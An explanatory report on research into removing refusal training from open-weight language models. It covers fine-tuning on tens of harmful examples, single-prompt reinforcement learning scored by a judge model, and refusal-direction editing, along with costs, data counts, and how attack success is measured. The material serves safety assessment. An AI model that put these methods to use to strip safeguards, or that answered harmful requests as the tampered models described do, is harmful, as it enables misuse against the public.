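# How little data it takes to remove safety training from open-weight language models

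## Open weights, safety training and what counts as attacker data

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to these closed models. Others publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. These open-weight models include Meta's Llama models, many of Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, reported that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in capability.

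Developers train most chat models to decline dangerous requests. Anyone who has the weights can remove that refusal by training the model on a few harmful examples. By comparison, teaching a model dangerous knowledge it lacks can take hundreds of millions of tokens (words or parts of words). Several proposed safeguards depend on how much data an attacker needs. Some try to detect the data before training, and others try to increase the amount required.

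### How a chat model comes to refuse

Training proceeds in stages. During pretraining, the model predicts text from an enormous collection, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This produces a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers, explains that a base model completes text and does not follow instructions. Given a question, it may well continue with similar questions.

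The developer next does instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good answers, and usually adds preference training, which pushes it towards the answers that people rank higher. Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches the model to refuse. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a third stage, in which the preferred response is to carry out a safe request and decline an unsafe one. In the paper's examples, the model should refuse "design a bomb" but not "design a cycle" or "provide the history of bombs", so it can't decide from the verb or the noun alone. The refusals themselves are much simpler, since most are short variations on "I can't explain that".

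These later stages use far less computation than pretraining. According to Türkoğlu's *Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days to pretrain GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations a second. Building instruction-following models from GPT-3 took another 4.9 for supervised training on example answers and 60 for preference training, together under 2% of the pretraining figure. That ratio is dated because newer models get far more reinforcement learning, but safety is also only one of the things the later stages teach. One public preference-training dataset contains 26,706 safety pairs, about a tenth of the total, according to *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026).

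### What holding the weights permits

A user of a hosted model sends text and gets text back. The company hosting it can filter both, watch for misuse, close accounts and patch the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe how much of this control is lost once the weights are public. A filter is a separate program, so a user with a local copy can leave it off. Nobody monitors the copy or can recall it. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do this with the larger gpt-oss model, which had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written.

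Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training a finished model further on a new, usually small, dataset. Some companies offer hosted fine-tuning of their closed models, where the customer uploads data and the provider runs the training. The provider can screen the data for harmful content first. No provider stands between an attacker and a downloaded model, so the attacker can use any obtainable data that works, whether or not it looks harmless.

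Fine-tuning a large model in full means updating every weight, which takes a great deal of memory. LoRA, the method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed, is far cheaper. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ fixed and learns a correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, with r very small. For a square matrix in GPT-3, d and k are both 12,288, so W₀ holds about 151 million numbers. With r equal to 2, B and A together hold about 49,000. On GPT-3, the method cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. A later variant, QLoRA, also compresses the fixed weights. Türkoğlu reports that it cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter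 model to under 48 gigabytes, about what one workstation graphics card holds.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes as text passes through its layers. They change from one request to the next, while the weights stay the same. Someone running the model locally can read and alter the activations. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, the activations for safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters after safety training. A refusal direction is roughly the line from one cluster to the other.

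*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a standard set of tests for such attacks, uses "tampering" for changes to either the weights or these internal representations. Tampering can be accidental. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records may weaken the model's refusals without meaning to.

### Removing refusals and adding knowledge

A model may fail to help with a dangerous task because it refuses or because it does not know how. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) distinguished these two causes when they attacked the company's own gpt-oss before its release.

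The researchers first trained the refusals away by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, held up. They then tried to make the model more capable in biology and cybersecurity, which took much more work. For biology, they gathered public and in-house datasets, built a new one to target a known weakness, and trained the model to use a web browser. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of, say, seven figures in dollars. They say assembling some of the datasets probably takes more expertise than a novice has.

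The two efforts had different results. The released model scored zero on one set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer. After the malicious fine-tuning, it exceeded the human expert baseline, and much of that gain must come from removing the refusals. On debugging laboratory protocols, where refusal had not been the obstacle, the model still fell short of experts, even after training on data aimed at that skill.

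The second aim needs much more data because the attacker has to teach the model new knowledge. Casper and colleagues note that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, from trillions of tokens. Safety training leaves most of that knowledge in place and changes when the model uses it. To reverse this change, an attacker has to teach one general lesson, roughly "answer these too", and every example teaches it. But if the model's training data didn't cover a procedure, the attacker needs text containing the steps, and text about one procedure is little help with the next.

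Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, measured compliance and knowledge separately. They removed the refusals of Llama models of several sizes, either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by suppressing the activations linked to refusal. Compliance with dangerous biology requests rose dramatically. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology held steady or improved, and it was higher in the larger models to begin with. They multiply compliance by accuracy and call the result effective dangerous capability. A model with 70% accuracy that complies with 10% of requests would score 0.07, and the same model at 95% compliance would score about 0.67 with no change in accuracy. The product is a rough guide, because a fully compliant model that guessed at random among four options would still score 0.25.

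### What an attacker has to supply

Claims about how little data an attack needs usually count only one kind of data. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, each example consists of a request and an answer for the model to imitate, called the label. Anyone can write a harmful request, but harmful answers take more work because somebody has to write them or get them from a model that already complies.

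Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, removed the refusals of fifteen models, of 7 to 20 billion parameters, with a single unlabelled prompt, meaning a request without any answer to imitate. Microsoft, where the method originated, describes the steps in a blog post (2026). The model generates several answers to a mildly harmful request, and a separate judge model scores them for how directly they comply and how detailed and usable they are. The scores are then used to update the model's weights, and the cycle repeats. The attacker writes only one example, a single sentence, but the training uses many answers and scores. The scores take the place of labels, and they come from a judge that someone else has already trained.

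"No harmful data" is an equally incomplete description. Fine-tuning on harmless requests and answers can weaken refusals, but it still requires a training run. Editing activations requires no training and no answers, though it does need some harmful requests to compare with harmless ones.

| Route | Harmful requests | Harmful answers | Judge model | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
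| Training on one unlabelled prompt | One | None supplied; the model generates them | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | No | No | No | Yes |
| Editing activations | Yes, with harmless ones for comparison | No | No | No |
| Teaching missing knowledge | Text or tasks from the dangerous field | Correct content, often from experts | Sometimes | Yes, usually much longer |

An attack also takes computing power and skill, which a count of examples doesn't measure. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 training configurations for each attack on each of their main models and reported the most harmful one that left the model usable. The number of examples is the same whether the first configuration works or only the fortieth. Casper and colleagues note that results are hard to compare because researchers variously measure the resources an attack needs in tokens, training steps, computing power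 and effort. They also doubt that training steps are much of a barrier, since even thousands may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether obtaining the data is a real bottleneck.

### How researchers measure success

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. A person or program judges which answers are harmful. The crudest method searches each answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if there are none.

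*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how far phrase matching can mislead. The paper studies jailbreaks, which reword a request to get past a model's refusals without changing its weights, but judging answers poses the same problem for tampering. One attack translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Phrase matching gave it a success rate of 96.0%, while a judge model that looked at the content of the answers gave it 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the final responses from one model and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English.

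The number of attempts also affects the reported success rate. Many studies count a request as answered if any one of several tries succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1%, ninety tries raise that chance to about 60% without any improvement in the attack.

The StrongREJECT score, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, grades the quality of an answer as well as the absence of a refusal. A judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling, the score is

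score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing − 2) / 8

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both counts. Souly and colleagues checked the score against human ratings of 1,361 answers. Phrase matching overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average on the 0-to-1 scale, and StrongREJECT by 0.01.

Suppose an attacker makes two tampered copies of a model that gets 60% on an ordinary exam, and tries each on 100 harmful requests. The first copy was so damaged by training that it answers everything with strings of unrelated words. None of these contains a refusal phrase, so phrase matching gives it a 100% success rate, but its mean StrongREJECT score is 0 and its exam mark has dropped to 15%. The second copy refuses 30 requests and answers the other 70 in detail, and each answer gets ratings of 4 and 4, for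 a score of 0.75. This copy is the dangerous one even though its success rate is only 70%, because its mean score is 0.525 and it still gets 59% on the exam.

StrongREJECT has a flaw too, because an answer can score well for being specific and convincing even when it is wrong. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained without dangerous biology texts, used a judge that rated correctness instead of convincingness. Correctness seems the better measure for a model that may write fluently but lack the knowledge.

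The exam mark in the example measures utility, a model's performance on ordinary tasks, usually compared with the untampered model. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found widespread evidence that jailbreaks reduce utility, and tampering can reduce it further. When Hossain and colleagues tuned an attack on Qwen3-8B purely for the highest StrongREJECT score, the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. In their main results, they accept an attack only if it lowers that accuracy by no more than a tenth of its original value, so this model must stay above about 53%.

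## Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples

The most direct way to remove a model's refusals is to collect harmful requests, pair each with a compliant answer, and fine-tune the model on the pairs. Researchers showed in 2023 that 100 pairs can be enough and that the training costs very little. They have since tested the method on larger and newer models and examined how useful the models remain afterwards.

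### How the training shifts probability

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a request. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the answers in the training data more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as a minimisation problem. Slightly simplified, the quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

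L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, xᵢ is the i-th request, aᵢ is the answer paired with it, and p(aᵢ | xᵢ; θ) is the probability that the model gives exactly that answer. An attacker uses the same formula as ordinary instruction tuning and changes only the data.

A language model writes one token at a time, so the training loss on an answer is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of its tokens. Suppose that, after a harmful request, a model gives 98% probability to a first token that begins a refusal and 1% to the token that begins the training answer. The training answer's first token adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss. A later token to which the model already gives 80% probability adds only about 0.2.

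The model computes a score for every possible token and converts the scores into these probabilities, which add up to 1. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the one in the training answer. In the example, training therefore pushes the compliant token's score up with a strength of 0.99 and the refusal token's score down with a strength of 0.98. The data doesn't need to contain refusals marked as wrong, because refusing loses probability whenever complying gains it. Both pushes weaken as the compliant token's probability approaches 1.

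None of this would matter much if the model learned to answer only the requests in the training set. But the same weights process every request, so an update for one request also changes the answers to others. After a small update of size η on request i, the loss on another request j changes by about

−η gᵢ · gⱼ

where gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients for the two requests, meaning lists of how steeply each loss changes with each weight. If the two lists point in similar directions, their product is positive, and the compliant answer to request j becomes more probable too, although the training never included it. Harmful requests on different subjects plausibly have this in common, given their near-identical refusals and the shared cluster of activations that Jain and colleagues found. An update that weakens the link between that cluster and refusing should weaken it for fraud as well as for malware.

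### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues attacked the open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat and, through OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained the models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful exchanges, which they took from an existing dataset and checked by hand. They then tested the models on 330 different requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4, the judge model, rated each answer from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers rated 5, a strict version of attack success rate.

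Ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of under $0.20. The paper's abstract features this result, but it concerns a hosted model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ten examples raised the rate from 0.3% to 50.0%. Fifty took it to 80.3%, and 100 took it no further. Still, the ten-example run on Llama updated the weights only five times, which is remarkably little training for a model that then gave the most harmful grade of answer to half the test requests. (Harmless instruction data also weakened refusals in both models, though much less.)

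In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the effect spreads to categories of harm left out of the training data. They fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on 100 pairs each, which took no more than an hour on one graphics processor (GPU). The 200 test questions covered three such categories: illegal activity, hate speech and malware. The models gave violating answers to between 0% and 25.5% of these questions before fine-tuning, and to between 98.0% and 99.5% afterwards.

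Yang and colleagues also varied the number of examples used to fine-tune Llama-2-13B-Chat. Training on 50 examples produced a violation rate of 93.0%, 100 produced 99.5%, and 500 produced 100%. According to the paper, the model's safety training used about 100,000 examples, a thousand times as many as the 100-example attack. Two people graded the answers of the model trained on 100 examples and put 76% of them in the worst of five classes of harm.

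The training data consisted of single exchanges in English, yet the change carried over to longer conversations and other languages. In 28 of 30 test conversations that began with an unsafe answer, the model's second answer was unsafe too. When the researchers translated the test questions into Chinese and French, violation rates for two of the attacked models ranged from 88.0% to 98.5%, up from 7.0% to 19.5% before the attack.

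The attacked models also kept most of their utility. Across six ordinary benchmarks, no model's average fell by more than 1.0 point, and InternLM-7B's rose by 2.6. Some losses on individual benchmarks were larger, such as Falcon-7B's drop from 27.2 to 20.8 on a set of hard reasoning problems.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) attacked a larger open-weight model than either group had, in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They used LoRA with compressed weights on one GPU, with a budget of under $200 that included generating the training data. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the fine-tuned one refused 5. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test went from 62% to 63%.

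Lermen and colleagues also tried 103 requests about copyright, a subject missing from their training data. With these included, the overall refusal rate was 1.9%, which implies about 12 refusals among the copyright requests. The fine-tuning therefore removed refusals less completely in the new category, even though many of those requests were fairly innocent. A person read all 886 answers to catch refusals that phrase matching had missed, but nobody graded how good the answers were. The researchers withheld their dataset and exact method to make copying harder, so this well-known result doesn't show how few examples a 70-billion-parameter model needs.

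According to *Badllama 3* (2024), the computing time needed to remove safety training fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. With standard methods, the attack took 5 minutes and cost under $0.50 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and took 45 minutes and cost under $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

### Where the method stands in 2026

Developers now take it for granted that supervised fine-tuning can remove the safeguards of any open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues, for example, cited earlier research as showing this when they attacked gpt-oss. Size seems to offer no protection, at least up to 70 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 64 harmful examples, and the models reached StrongREJECT scores of 0.86 and 0.93. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy,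 Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open-weight models of 8 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples, as few as ten of them harmful, and found that the outcome depended heavily on how they ran the training.

Most of the early studies checked utility only with general benchmarks. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, April 2026) made a broader comparison between fine-tuning and direction removal. Direction removal estimates a model's refusal direction, then edits the weights once, without training, so that the model can no longer produce activations along that direction. Halloran applied both methods to three instruction-tuned models and three related reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, of which 100 (2%) were harmful.

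The table shows the share of StrongREJECT's harmful requests that each model refused and its average loss of utility across seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after fine-tuning | Refusals after direction removal | Utility lost, fine-tuning | Utility lost, direction removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4% | 24.6% | 38.7% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
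| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5% | 50.8% | 22.4% | 16.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 81.2% | 34.8% | 70.6% | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 45.4% | 21.7% | 26.2% | 14.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning | 39.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Fine-tuning removed more refusals on three of the six models, and direction removal did on the other three. But fine-tuning reduced utility much more, by an average of 13.4% compared with 2.2% for direction removal. Instruction-following declined most, and Llama-3.1-8B's score on one test of it fell from 79.9% to 30.9% after fine-tuning but stayed at about 80% after direction removal. The fine-tuned models also made up more information. When Halloran had the models summarise council meetings, fine-tuning raised the share of summaries with factual errors by an average of 41.2 percentage points,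 while direction removal lowered it slightly.

Halloran then tested the models on two harmful tasks. In the first, each model wrote prompts meant to make another model break its rules. Removing the refusal direction raised the success rate in all twelve pairings of attacker and target, while fine-tuning lowered it in six. In the second, the models answered 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, and a judge model decided whether each answer would help. Models with the refusal direction removed scored higher than the fine-tuned ones in every case, and three of the fine-tuned models scored lower than the originals.

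The cyberattack scores are weaker evidence than that ranking suggests. The untampered Llama-3.1-8B already gave helpful answers to 98.1% of the cyberattack requests, but refused 98.4% of the StrongREJECT requests. So the cyberattack test must consist largely of requests this model never refused, and removing its refusals could hardly raise the score. Some of the gaps between methods are also tiny, such as 98.0% against 97.8% for Qwen3-4B.

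Halloran concludes that this kind of fine-tuning is ineffective for producing capable malicious assistants. That seems too strong for fine-tuning in general, because the study used a single recipe for all six models, and 98% of its training examples were harmless text completions. Murphy and colleagues use that kind of mixture to get harmful examples past the screening of hosted services, but an attacker who has the weights doesn't need it. Training on thousands of text completions could well damage instruction-following by itself. The 2023 attacks, which used only harmful examples, left general benchmark scores almost unchanged, and Hossain and colleagues found a highly effective attack on every model they tried within their limit on lost utility. Halloran's results do show that a careless recipe can make a model much less competent.

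Halloran also found that fine-tuning on 243,000 harmless instruction examples restored some refusals in all six models that had lacked a refusal direction. This could help someone repair a tampered model, but an attacker would skip this step.

### What the example counts leave out

"One hundred examples" means 100 different examples, and training usually goes through them repeatedly. Yang and colleagues showed each of theirs to the models more than a dozen times. Qi and colleagues found that the number of passes made little difference with 100 harmful examples. It mattered much more with ten examples that contained nothing overtly harmful but trained the model to put obedience first. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same ten examples produced a harmfulness rate of 7.3% after three passes, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten.

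The count also leaves out the work of choosing examples. Yang and colleagues had one language model generate questions, 11,692 after removing duplicates, and had another write the answers. They grouped similar questions, sampled across the groups for variety, then checked the final 100 pairs by hand and corrected the grammar. It isn't clear how much of this care was necessary. With 100 examples, raising the number of harmful categories from two to ten increased an automated harmfulness score only from 0.0138 to 0.0153. Qi and colleagues took their examples from an existing collection, and 50 were enough to get most of the effect on Llama.

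Training settings can also determine whether the same examples remove a model's refusals. *Safe LoRA* (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 and Llama-3 on the same harmful examples and found that Llama-3 kept its refusals until the researchers changed a setting, although its refusals were weaker than Llama-2's to begin with. Results also vary by chance. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), which used harmless data, repeated its training runs and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training. Harmful compliance differed between repeats by a median of 5 percentage points, and by as much as 26.

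Hossain and colleagues got their results with 64 examples by running 30 trials for each attack and keeping the best. The best of 30 may be partly luck, so it may not show how a typical run turns out. An attacker can still use a lucky result, because the attack requires only one successful copy of the model. But to identify that copy, the attacker needs a set of test requests and a way to score the answers, which the count of training examples doesn't include.

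The search adds to the cost but does not make it prohibitive. At the prices in *Badllama 3*, forty runs on an 8-billion-parameter model would cost under $20, and thirty runs on a 70-billion-parameter model would cost under $75. Generating and scoring the test answers would cost extra. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) points out that the attacker alone controls the fine-tuning budget, so a safeguard that survives a short run may fail in a longer one.

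Published counts can also be too high. *Deep Ignorance*, which compares the attacks in earlier papers, notes that some researchers trained for much longer than their attacks needed. Most papers report how much data they used without trying to find the minimum. Qi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tested several dataset sizes, which makes their figures more informative, but their smallest datasets had ten and fifty examples, respectively.

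These example counts apply only to the first person to carry out an attack. *Badllama 3* reports that the matrices added by a LoRA run on Llama 3 fit in a file of under 100 megabytes. Anyone who obtains that file can add it to their own copy of the same model and immediately remove its refusals, without any examples or training.

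## Training on one unlabelled prompt with a judge model

An attacker who uses reinforcement learning does not need to supply harmful answers, because the model writes its own and a judge model scores them. Russinovich and colleagues (February 2026) used this approach to remove the refusals of fifteen open-weight models with a single unlabelled prompt. They used a widely used training method and rewarded the models for complying with a harmful request.

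### How a model learns without reference answers

The underlying method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to improve mathematical reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model being trained. Older methods often train a second network, called a critic, to predict an answer's score, and then reinforce answers that score higher than predicted. GRPO has no critic and instead compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same request.

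In each round the model samples a group of answers, and each answer i receives a score rᵢ. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

An answer that scores above the group's mean has a positive advantage, so training raises its probability. The standard version also lowers the probability of answers below the mean. Russinovich and colleagues used a variant that only reinforces answers above the mean, and they added a penalty for drifting from the original model, which helps preserve utility.

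Suppose a model gives four answers to a mildly harmful request, and a judge model scores them from 0 to 1 for compliance. With these invented scores, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.35:

| Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0.0 | −0.85 |
| Refusal with some background | 0.1 | −0.57 |
| Vague outline | 0.2 | −0.28 |
| Full answer | 0.9 | +1.70 |

The model generated the full answer itself, so nobody had to write one, and the judge scored it highest of the four. The update makes such answers more common, which raises the average score that later answers are compared with. If a later group scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the mean is 0.85, so an answer scoring 0.8 is now below average.

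The same formula shows when the method fails. If all four answers are refusals with a score of 0, each one equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that round. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in general, makes the related point that the advantage is only informative when the scores in a group differ. A model that complies with a request 20% of the time gives at least one compliant answer in a group of four about 59% of the time. At a compliance rate of 0.1%, that happens in only 0.4% of groups. (A graded score softens this somewhat, because one refusal may be more forthcoming than another.)

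Microsoft presents it as surprising that training on a mild request weakened refusals of much worse ones, but the mildness may also have made the training possible. The prompt asks for disinformation, and GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, answered 20% of the fake-news requests in one of the paper's benchmarks before any tampering. The model might have learned nothing from a request it always refused. The defence in *Token Buncher* (2025) exploits this dependence on varied answers by training a model so that its answers to harmful requests hardly vary.

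Reinforcement learning from one example had already worked in mathematics. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model specialised for maths on a single problem, and its accuracy on a test of 500 problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same result. The model was likely to solve the training problem even before training, and part of the gain may have come from learning to present answers in the expected format. Almost every problem they tried as the single example worked, except those on which the model rarely earned any reward. One problem also provided a lot of training data, because the model wrote 1,024 answers to it at every step, and more than a million before it began to overfit.

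### Results on fifteen models

Russinovich and colleagues tested the fifteen models, which came from six families, on five sets of harmful requests and six tests of utility. They multiplied the average attack success rate by the fraction of the original model's utility that remained, so that an attack that broke the model would score low. Training on one prompt scored 79% on this combined measure, and training on a full set of harmful requests scored 81%. Direction removal scored 69%, and a pruning method that deletes the parameters most involved in refusing scored 58%.

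The results for GPT-OSS-20B show what goes into such a score.

| Test | Original | One prompt | Full prompt set | Direction removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench | 13% | 93% | 91% | 70% |
| AdvBench | 0% | 94% | 86% | 98% |
| HarmBench | 0% | 96% | 87% | 98% |
| JailbreakBench | 0% | 91% | 77% | 96% |
| StrongREJECT | 0% | 46% | 61% | 18% |
| Instruction-following (utility) | 69% | 56% | 67% | 66% |

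Sorry-Bench sorts its requests into 44 categories. The original model refused every request in 25 of them, but after training on one prompt it answered at least 60% of the requests in every category. Some categories are fairly innocent, such as medical and legal advice, but others cover malware, terrorism and violent crime, and the training prompt had nothing to do with any of these.

Across all fifteen models, one-prompt training produced a mean success rate of 89% on AdvBench but a mean StrongREJECT score of only 0.59. The lower StrongREJECT score shows that a model can comply with a harmful request without answering it well. The same safety classifier judged answers on AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and it seems to count nonsensical answers as harmful too readily. One direction-removed model in the study had lost nearly all its abilities and solved under 2% of grade-school maths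 problems, yet the classifier counted 85% to 90% of its answers as harmful. The same model scored below 1% on Sorry-Bench and StrongREJECT, which use other judges.

### A tuned method against downloaded models

That broken model matters for the headline comparison. Russinovich and colleagues tuned their own training settings for each model family to avoid losses of utility, and used the judge's scores to decide when to stop each run. For direction removal, they tuned nothing and downloaded versions that other people had made and published. Four of these were Ministral models, from the French company Mistral, and all four were badly damaged. Two did no better than guessing on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Another appears, from its name, to derive from an older Ministral release than the model it was compared with.

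Direction removal averaged about 38% on the four Ministral models, which accounts for the whole ten-point gap between it and one-prompt training. On the other eleven models, the paper's own results average about 80% for both methods. One-prompt training did better on six of the eleven, and direction removal did better on five, including all four ordinary Qwen models. The damage to the Ministral models probably reflects how those particular copies were made, because Halloran found that careful direction removal reduced utility by only 2.2% on average. The pruning average has a similar weakness, because pruning left two of the ten models it covers unable to do simple arithmetic problems. The published pruning code didn't support the other models.

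The results show that reinforcement learning on one prompt removes refusals about as well as editing activations does, but they don't establish that it works better. They also show that it works more consistently than whatever an attacker happens to find online.

Training on only one prompt also weakened some abilities in ways that the overall utility figures can obscure. GPT-OSS-20B kept 102% of its original utility by the paper's measure, because better scores on two of the tests offset a fall in instruction-following from 69% to 56%. Seven of the fifteen models lost at least 10 points on instruction-following after one-prompt training, and one of DeepSeek's reasoning models fell from 59% to 25%. Qwen3-14B kept most of its instruction-following but dropped from 92% to 71% in grade-school maths. After training on the full set, no model lost more than 8 points on instruction-following, though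 the models were not much more compliant than after one-prompt training.

The models also differed in how much safety training there was to remove. Before this training, the three DeepSeek models gave harmful answers to 40–59% of the test requests, so their high final scores are less impressive than those of GPT-OSS-20B or Gemma 2, which started near zero on most of the tests.

### What changed inside the models

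Russinovich and colleagues then looked for signs that the training had changed more than the wording of the answers. They asked Google's Gemma3-12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 Sorry-Bench requests from 0 to 9, before and after training on the one prompt. They calculated each rating as the average of the ten possible digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. The mean rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96. Individual ratings fell for 93 of the 100 requests and rose for 3.

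They interpret this as a change in the model's internal notion of harm. That may be right, but ratings are also outputs, and training that rewards compliance could lower them without changing how the model represents the requests. The mean rating of nearly 6 out of 9 also suggests that the model still identified most of the requests as harmful while answering them.

In a second experiment, the researchers compared Gemma2-9B's activations for harmful and harmless requests, both before and after training. From each version of the model, they extracted a refusal subspace, a small set of directions instead of a single refusal direction. The two subspaces were on average 29.2 degrees apart, where 0 would mean identical and 90 entirely unrelated.

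The researchers then altered the original model's activations while it responded to 42 harmful requests, all of which it normally refused. Removing its own refusal subspace cut refusals to 28.6%, while removing the trained model's subspace cut them only to 61.9%. When they replaced the original subspace with the trained model's, refusals rose from 28.6% to 47.6%. Training had evidently shifted the refusal subspace without erasing it, and the new subspace could still partly replace the original. However, the experiment covered only one model and 42 requests, so that rise is just eight more refusals, and it included no comparison with randomly chosen directions.

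### Weaker transfer in image models

The researchers also attacked a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 that other researchers had trained for safety. They used 200 prompts for sexual images and a classifier that scored each image for harmfulness. On new prompts of the same kind, the share of harmful images rose from 56% to nearly 90%, with little change in general image quality. Using only ten prompts had a similar effect. Violent and disturbing images increased less, and less consistently.

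Russinovich and colleagues suggest that a language model already has the abilities that its refusals conceal, so training can release them all at once. An image model, by contrast, may never have learned some kinds of harmful image properly, or safety training may have partly suppressed the concepts themselves. In that case the attacker has to teach the missing concepts, and training on prompts for sexual images doesn't teach the model to depict violence. This explanation fits the distinction between removing refusals and adding knowledge, but the study did not test it. The image model also produced harmful images for more than half of the sexual prompts before the attack, so its safety training can't have been very strong.

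### The judge as a source of data

The judge's scores replace labels, so the result depends on how well the judge can tell a useful harmful answer from a refusal, an evasion or gibberish. Russinovich and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is far stronger than most of the models they attacked. It learned to make these distinctions from a very large amount of training data, including any human judgements in that data.

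The judge also worked from long written instructions, which include eight example requests and answers with their correct scores. Three of these examples are compliant answers to harmful requests. The attacked model never sees the examples, but they help determine every score it gets. In this sense the method does use a few labelled harmful examples, in the judge's instructions rather than the training set.

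Earlier work suggests that attackers don't need a closed model to do the judging. In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO and 64 harmful requests, again without answers. Their judge was one of those five models, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. A model can evidently grade harmful answers that it would refuse to write, so an attacker can run the whole process without sending anything to a company that might notice.

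With reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues reached an average attack success rate of 96%, counting only answers that received the highest of five harmfulness ratings. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 64 requests, with answers from a model that had no refusals, reached about 85%. On the two Llama models, supervised fine-tuning also reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks by 12 to 14 points, while reinforcement learning raised it slightly on one and lowered it by 6 points on the other. *Token Buncher* likewise concludes that harmful reinforcement learning weakens safety more than supervised fine-tuning does and reduces general ability less.

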